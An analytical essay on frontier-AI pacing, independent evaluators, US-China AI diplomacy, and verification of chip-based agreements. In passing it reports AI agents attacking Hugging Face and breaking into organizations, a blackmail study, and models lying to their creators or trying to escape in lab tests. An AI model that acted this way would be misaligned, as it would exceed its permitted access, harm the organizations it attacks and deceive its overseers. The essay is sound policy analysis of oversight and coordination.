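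Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. Even these totals are optimistic, because older models could keep helping with research during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule is therefore best seen as a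 trial of the method, and Amodei calls it a small first step.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. A worldwide agreement that everyone kept would remove only the first reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. In January, Amodei had agreed with Hassabis that he would favor a pause if every competitor joined, though nobody had specified how long it would last.

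### What the evaluators can see

The promise to admit outside evaluators produced more than any other September pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

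Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear had some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for publicly available models. In early December Mowshowitz credited the companies for letting evaluators in, but wrote that the promise of full access had "not entirely survived contact with reality".

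Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was the wrong choice because it has too few people for the job and some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself acknowledges. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic chose METR and can dismiss it, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor.

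In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding is useful, but it is weak evidence of METR's independence because it supports what Amodei had been saying since September. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own commitments would be stronger evidence.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI favors setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Webtekno adds that outsiders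 can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code, and that the proposal has no means of enforcement.

OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. By then the four leaders had known for 11 weeks that they all favored pacing, but OpenAI had no way to see whether the others were doing it.

### Does a slowdown suit the leaders?

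A company that is ahead may gain if everyone slows down together, because it can keep selling the best products while its competitors lose the chance to catch up. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to reach them. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his second essay, quotes the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who makes much the same charge of regulatory capture as David Sacks did in 2025. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei would give a regulator great power over AI without explaining how to keep the regulator honest.

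One reply is that companies outside the leading pair endorsed pacing too. Google's and xAI's endorsements carry some weight, but they were brief and committed the companies to little. The details of Amodei's proposal are stronger evidence. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly bind the leaders. A company still catching up could train a model as good as those already on the market and deploy it immediately, so a wait of two or three months could use up much of a leader's advantage. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. An incumbent looking for protection would more likely ask for one lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits.

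But a leading company that slows down alone helps its competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, although Hassabis had supported pacing in September. Logan Kilpatrick, also of Google, had said that month that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic was willing to wait 14 days by itself and 60 to 90 days under a law that binds everyone. That offer is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from fear of both the technology and rivals, or mainly from a wish to hold rivals back.

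## How Washington and Beijing responded to the warnings of 2026

The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would not bind Chinese companies, the closest rivals of the leading American ones. His September essay therefore also called for coordination between governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, and China's Foreign Ministry attacked the proposal a day later. Over the next ten weeks, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and talked about "guardrails". But during the same period, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips.

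### Why Trump refused to slow down

Trump's main reason was the race with China. On September 13 he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). On September 24, the day he hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

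He also had an economic reason. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in November Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". If China agreed to slow down and could prove that it had, his first reason would be much weaker, but the economic one would remain because a joint slowdown could also reduce the value of American AI companies.

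### An accord without legal force

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

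The companies accepted deadlines when they met administration officials on December 3. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By December 31, the companies are to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls.

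The technical controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, so the summer's incidents probably influenced the administration. But none of the reported commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires anyone's approval before a release. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had resisted a general slowdown, yet Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, which suggests they did not expect it to slow them down much.

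### Chip controls before the Shenzhen summit

The administration did use its legal powers to restrict China. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

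The AI warnings do not fully explain the rule. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Trump's officials had been arguing for months about how far to go. Trump had put off tougher limits because he did not want to insult China just before his visit. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under license, and Trump has suggested selling them its better Blackwell chips in two or three years. A government that cared only about winning the race might refuse to sell either chip. Trump argues, in remarks quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), that China would then make its own.

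The incidents gave officials a new argument for staying ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defense was for American labs to "continue at the frontier". The first claim was false, because OpenAI's agents had carried out the year's best-known attack and Anthropic's models had broken into three other organizations.

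### What Beijing objected to

In his essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate, but he also asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Relations were already tense because three American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, a method called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

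Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the Chinese objection more calmly. If the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Amodei's two requests are compatible if American companies use their lead to slow down, since a longer lead would let them spend more time on safety without falling behind. But a joint slowdown would then keep China in second place, much as the Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb. Chip controls may therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. So far Bessent has talked about keeping the lead and hasn't proposed using any of it for safety.

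China also has commercial reasons to continue. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that Chinese developers are catching up and that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, American models' share of usage fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year, though American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

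China's own statements emphasize human control of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted them. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. None of these statements commits China to a slower pace of AI development.

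China's main international project on AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded on July 29, 2026, that focuses on open-source models and poorer countries. China had proposed it a year earlier, so it was not a response to the Hugging Face attack. Its focus on open-source models is also hard to reconcile with pacing and human control, because a developer cannot take back a model that anyone can download.

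### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When they met again in September, officials held talks on AI that week even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Both governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

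The White House also announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The results of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 are much vaguer. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, but that they "didn't get into" definitions, according to a Reuters report reprinted in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this as an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", which sounds more definite than what Trump described. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, called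 this a new move for him and found no further details.

Bessent went further in his CNBC interview, saying that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the full remark). The first commitment covers every military decision made with AI, while the second covers only major actions. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Xinhua's account of Xi's words is about AI in general. Trump and Xi did sign a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, but the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists the declaration's subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies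 and reform of the United Nations.

| Agreement (2026) | Who has confirmed it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits (September) | The White House, in a fact sheet | What it should produce |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, in interviews and at a press conference | What they are, and when they would apply |
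| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Which actions are "major", and how anyone would check |

An earlier promise had a firmer basis in the White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden, which stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by November 28, 2026, neither government had explained how the new military understanding would work.

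Trump and Xi have another chance to settle details at the G20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend. Reuters expected them to discuss unresolved issues there, namely tariff cuts and the trade truce.

### Racing for the sake of safety

Bessent's argument that the best defense is to stay at the frontier fits the security dilemma Jervis described, because defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. An AI system that helps engineers find and repair weaknesses in American networks can also find weaknesses in Chinese ones. China has little reason to regard such a system as purely defensive, and American officials have the same problem with Chinese models. Similarly, Washington presents its chip controls as protection, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain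 China.

Military planning adds to the suspicion. On September 30, the day after the White House accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries.

It is harder to show that the warnings sped up the race. Both countries were competing before July, the main American chip controls were already four years old, and Trump said in September that he wanted to leave things as they were. The warnings did not slow the race, and they gave officials another argument for competing. It is unknown whether they also made either government spend more or move sooner.

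### The race as an argument against rules

The race may also persist because it is useful to people who oppose regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that it rests on three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead.
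- Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
- The lead is worth more to national security than the safety it costs.

He rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by dropping rules may soon disappear, leaving the country without either. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Unregulated AI could help a country's enemies attack it, spread the ability to make biological weapons and eventually produce systems nobody can control.

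Abiri is right that a lead must last to be worth much, but a small gap in test scores can reflect a larger gap in ability, especially when both systems are close to the maximum score. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, as he acknowledges, and whether his second point holds for AI depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan would hardly delay a developer, whereas the 90-day wait that Amodei has suggested could use up most of a short lead. The race is therefore a weak argument against transparency rules, though it is a stronger argument against pacing by one country alone.

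He thinks the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Trump's worry about trillions of dollars fits this account, because it is a reason to oppose regulation even if China is no threat. But company lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because Trump kept using the race as a reason to refuse a slowdown after OpenAI endorsed pacing in September 2026 and asked Congress for a safety law.

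An argument can also be true even if it serves somebody's interests. Abiri tries to show only that dropping safety rules is a bad way to run a race, not that there is no race.

### Limited cooperation between rivals

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. However fiercely two countries compete, both benefit from being able to explain that a cyberattack was an accident before the other retaliates. The channel requires no inspections and doesn't reduce either country's lead. After Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to warn their neighbors for much the same reasons. But the hotline did not stop nuclear arsenals from growing. The new channel's scope is also uncertain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify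 using it, so it is impossible to say whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified.

The military understanding needs verification far more than the incident channel does, and it has none. No government wants its own weapons to start a war by mistake, but in a crisis the side that lets machines decide may act first, and each side may fear that the other is about to do so. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved", and outsiders could hardly distinguish this from careful review.

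These small agreements might still lead to larger ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in Shenzhen that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build trust between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He counted AI and chip controls among the contentious subjects.

### Do the two leaders accept the danger?

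The leaders may not see a serious danger, and both the security dilemma and limited cooperation explanations depend on their seeing one and having trouble dealing with it together. According to Sputnik, Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. On November 20 he said AI "may be too super" and announced the joint guardrails, but at the same press conference he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who expected the winner to lose control of the technology probably wouldn't say that.

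Trump's words alone don't show whether he thinks the danger is large, since a leader who thinks the prize is enormous may race even if he does. It is more informative that in the autumn of 2026 neither Trump nor Xi publicly offered to limit frontier AI development if the other did too. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each side would prefer joint restraint to a race, so a leader who accepted the danger but distrusted his rival should at least ask on what terms both could stop. In 1946 Baruch and Gromyko each proposed a detailed plan to rid the world of atomic weapons, although neither side trusted the other. Trump and Xi might have thought an AI deal impossible to verify, or Trump might have expected to win. But the simplest explanation, at least in Trump's case, is that he does not think the danger is large enough to need a deal.

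Xi is harder to judge. He asked for human control of AI at both autumn meetings, which may be a sign of real concern or just the standard language of Chinese diplomacy. His government has not publicly described a catastrophe it thinks AI could cause, or said what it would give up to prevent one.

By the standard set at the start, recognition requires the people with the power to act to acknowledge the danger where the others can hear them. The heads of four AI companies did so in September. Trump and Xi have acknowledged in general terms that AI carries risks, but they have not told each other in public that losing control of it could ruin both countries. The two people best placed to slow the race therefore still lack common knowledge of that danger, and the events of 2026 cannot show how they would behave if they had it.

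Trump may be changing his position on AI guardrails, which he refused two months before announcing joint ones. In those two months, his party lost the midterm elections, and NPR reports that a growing number of technology outages in the United States led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The election loss and the outages may have pushed him toward guardrails without changing his mind about the risk of catastrophe.

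Some other leaders have been more receptive. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing on September 16, and eight EU countries backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. But Europe's developers are far behind the American and Chinese ones, and Europe took no part in the talks between Trump and Xi.

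## Alarming evidence or means of coordination: where effort helps most

People who want more restraint in AI can produce alarming evidence, such as misalignment demonstrations, tests of dangerous capabilities and accident reports. They can also build the means of coordination, such as draft agreements, incident channels, trained inspectors, ways to check how others use their computing power, and pledges that take effect only if others join. Alarming evidence deserves most of their time and money if missing common knowledge is the main obstacle, but the means of coordination deserve more if people already see the danger and cannot rely on one another.

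Some projects try to do both. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

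### What alarming evidence can do

Evidence helps most when people would act if they knew how large the danger was. It is also fairly easy to produce, since a small team can run an experiment and publish it without government permission.

The strongest evidence for this strategy is what happened after the attack on Hugging Face. In *The Curve Bends You*, a report on an October 2026 conference, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation with frightening AI companies' employees and alerting the public and Washington. But the people he met there already followed AI closely, and polls of the general public hardly changed. The effect on companies is better documented, because OpenAI cited the attack as a reason for pausing some of its training.

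Alarming evidence can fail to prompt action because people disagree about what it shows, as they did over the blackmail study. It can also speed up rivals, since evidence that a technology is dangerous is often evidence that it is powerful. If a test shows that a model can break into secure networks, an army can see what it could gain from having such a model. Similarly, proof that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory might have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, or to expand their own programs in secret.

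The companies that run the most advanced models have the best evidence and often the most to lose by publishing it. People also get used to bad news. According to If Anyone Builds It, people around 2010 sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people took little notice.

### Would the world answer a warning shot?

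The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, advises against waiting to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Few people do this work, so restricting it would disrupt little, and many experts thought a laboratory accident could have caused COVID-19. Yet the research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025.

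Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a strong response to a shock is the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to propose the ban. But officials who want to race to build superintelligence will have plans ready too, and the Iraq example gives no reason to expect governments to choose the better plan.

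People who have studied possible warning shots think that one would have to meet several conditions to bring restraint. It would have to come early enough to leave time for a response, and it would have to be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People would also have to blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result. Likely candidates each fail somewhere:

- A pandemic started with AI's help would shock everyone, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved.
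- A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI. But hackers have attacked power grids before, and the obvious response is to buy better AI for defense.
- A striking military success for AI would make other armies want it.

On this reasoning, it is quite possible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response. The Hugging Face attack was sudden, and investigators traced it to AI agents within days, but it did little damage that the public could see. Several executives responded by endorsing pacing, while Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that AI attacks were a reason to stay at the frontier.

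The list of conditions may be too strict, however, because it is a test of whether one event would bring effective action against superintelligence. Several weaker events might together achieve what none could alone.

### Preparing for one

Others in AI safety think that warning shots are likely enough to prepare for. They propose first making sure that warning shots are noticed, through incident reports, capability tests and whistleblower protections. They also worry that a steady stream of slightly worse news will never feel like an alarm. Experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people took climate change more seriously when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown gradually rising temperatures. One suggestion is therefore for government AI institutes to publish a single prominent report every six months instead of many small ones.

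Another proposal is to prepare an explanation, a policy and a list of officials to brief, for use in the first 72 hours after an event, before people conclude that one company made one mistake. Developers and governments could also decide in advance, when they have less reason to explain an event away, which events would make them act.

The case for drafting policies early is strong, because the governments that responded to Chernobyl had drafts to work from. The case for emphasizing the first 72 hours is weaker, because Amodei called for pacing eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and 17 days after METR and Redwood Research published their investigations. A careful account of what happened may matter more than a fast one. People waiting for a disaster may also be tempted to exaggerate ambiguous incidents, which would make a real warning harder to believe.

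### Five developers and a conditional pledge

Even if all developers are alarmed, they may need help to pause together. Suppose five developers are each willing to pause if enough of the others do. A would pause alone. B and C would each pause only if at least two others did, D only if at least three did, and E only if all four did.

If the developers announce their decisions one by one, A pauses and nobody follows, because B and C each need two others to pause and D and E need even more. If a contract instead binds each developer only when all five have signed, every signatory can count on four others. That is enough even for E, so all five can sign.

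The contract works even though none of them has learned anything new about the danger. It removes the risk of pausing when too few others do, providing the assurance that was missing in the two-player game.

If one developer refuses on any terms, the rest may still be able to agree.

| Developer that refuses | Developers still willing to pause |
|---|---|
| E | A, B, C and D |
| D | A, B and C |
| B or C | A |
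| A | None |

The most reluctant developer is the easiest to do without, while losing a fairly willing one can end the whole agreement. If E refuses, the other four each still have three partners, which is enough for D. If B refuses, E no longer has the four partners it needs and withdraws. That leaves D with only two, so D withdraws as well, and C is left with one.

This assumes that E's progress doesn't make the others want more partners. If E pulls ahead and each of the remaining four wants one more partner than before, D needs four but can have only three. D withdraws, then B and C, and finally A. A contract without E may therefore need some way to slow E down, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did with countries that stayed out.

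The rule for when the contract takes effect also matters. If all five must sign, E can demand favors in return for signing. If four signatures are enough, E might pretend to be unwilling so that it can race while the others wait. The Montreal Protocol could take effect without every country, but the countries that ratified it had to account for most of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

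An alarm could lead all five developers to pause even without a contract. If new evidence made B willing to pause with only one partner, B would follow A, and then C, D and E would each pause because enough others already had. But if the same evidence convinced A that it was too dangerous to fall behind alone, A would wait for a partner and nobody would pause. In either case, all five could still sign the contract. An outsider who can't tell how an alarm would change each developer's conditions therefore has good reason to prefer the contract.

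How well a contract works depends on how well compliance can be checked. If each developer suspects that one of the others will secretly cheat, it counts on one fewer partner. E then withdraws, followed by D, then B and C, and only A pauses.

### How ready verification is

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement by controlling AI chips. It divides the work into monitoring chips in known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

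| Task | What inspectors could use now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor known data centers | Site visits, cameras and, if necessary, switching off the power | Nobody has reliable tools for checking what the chips compute while keeping company secrets safe |
| Track new chips | Checks at the few companies that make them and their parts | Smaller, hidden factories may become possible later |
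| Find hidden chips | Satellite images, electricity records and informants | Small or disguised sites look like ordinary buildings |

Site visits are the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable now, but they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. More ambitious methods would let a developer prove what its chips had computed without revealing its model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that one such cryptographic proof would multiply the computing power needed by 500,000.

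Inspectors might also have to check research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers submit the code for training runs on monitored chips, so that inspectors can look for forbidden new methods. If an agreement limited training on AI-generated text, inspectors could use software to look for such text in the training data. These checks would not reveal work on secret computers, but a cheater would probably want to use the large monitored clusters eventually.

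Finding hidden chips is the weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data center by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match its computing power. Satellites can usually find a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site equivalent to 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

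The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a disguised site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is about what developers need to train a frontier model. But their estimates use public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much more.

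The problem will get harder with time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slow rate, or in seven months at the fast one. Barnett, who works at MIRI, also notes that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. An agreement reached after someone has trained such a model would have to control every computer able to run it, and a few chips may be enough to do so.

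Researchers still think useful agreements are possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude that inspectors could probably verify many agreements, even ones needed very soon, given enough political will and some help from the countries they inspected. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) says the tools aren't ready. He expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to catch cheating. He says he isn't an expert, but his account fits the specialists' view.

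Governments could already verify a crude pause, but it would probably halt existing AI services as well as the training of new models. Better verification tools would let data centers keep running permitted work, so governments would give up much less by agreeing to a pause. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers building these tools as a small group.

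### Mechanisms that nobody wants to use

Building a means of coordination does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The World Health Organization's pool for sharing vaccine patents received many endorsements but no contributions. The US-China channel for AI incidents may be starting the same way. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November, two months after the two governments discussed it, and that officials relied mostly on personal contacts.

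Governments may also find a mechanism too intrusive. Plan A, a proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections. Critics called this Orwellian. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that American pharmacies already follow similar rules for drugs such as Xanax. The comparison is fair for the registration rules, but it doesn't cover the power Plan A would eventually give each country to halt the other's AI chips at any time.

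Barnett finds a better precedent in the START nuclear arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts today's leaders would accept similar monitoring for AI, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

Competitors may distrust a coordination mechanism because of who designs it. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Demis Hassabis's idea for an industry-funded body to test powerful models before release. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading labs of using safety as cover to form a "cartel", as diena.lt's *„OpenAI“, „Anthropic“ ir „Google“ nori sukurti DI standartų instituciją* reports. He agreed that AI needs safeguards but objected to those labs writing them.

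One way around such resistance is to start with an agreement that requires little of its parties. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several possible agreements from Amodei's September essay. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The easy agreements could give inspectors and diplomats practice, but they would do little to slow the race.

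In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they still want the United States to prepare for it by developing verification technology and opening talks. They think their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without this preparation. Preparing is reasonable even for someone who doubts the danger, since it commits nobody to a pause. But they also want to extend the American lead over China, which may make China less willing to accept inspections.

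### When to shift effort

Both strategies are necessary because they work at different speeds. An alarm can change minds within weeks, while governments may need years to develop reliable monitoring tools and train inspectors. Barnett warns that by the time governments agree that restraint is necessary, they could have lost the means to impose it, and that nobody can tell in advance when that point will come. But without an alarm, governments may never accept inspections. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) combines the two strategies in a scenario that begins after a warning shot and uses the available verification tools.

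Verification can also make alarming evidence more credible, because a finding from inspectors both sides accept would be harder to dismiss than a company's warning about its own model.

How to divide the effort depends on the audience. The heads of several leading AI companies have already said that progress is too fast, and OpenAI complains that it cannot see what safety standards its rivals follow. These companies would probably learn less from another frightening experiment than from a way to check on one another. Trump and Xi have not publicly asked on what terms both sides could stop, so better inspection tools alone are unlikely to persuade them. They may first need evidence from people they trust. American and Chinese researchers could help provide both the evidence and the inspection tools by working together, as they did on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,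 2026), which calls for more joint research and testing.

Some future events should change how effort is divided. If leaders start rejecting agreements because they could not detect cheating, verification deserves more effort. If joint tests show that verification tools work and governments still ignore them, persuasion deserves more. Another serious incident that changed nobody's position would suggest that further alarming evidence has little value.

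On present evidence, an extra year of work would probably achieve more if spent on coordination than on producing alarming evidence. The incidents of 2026 happened without anyone trying to raise an alarm, and more capable agents will probably cause others. Outside investigators are still needed to establish what happened, so there is good reason to keep funding them. But inspectors and monitoring tools will be ready for the next incident only if someone prepares them beforehand.
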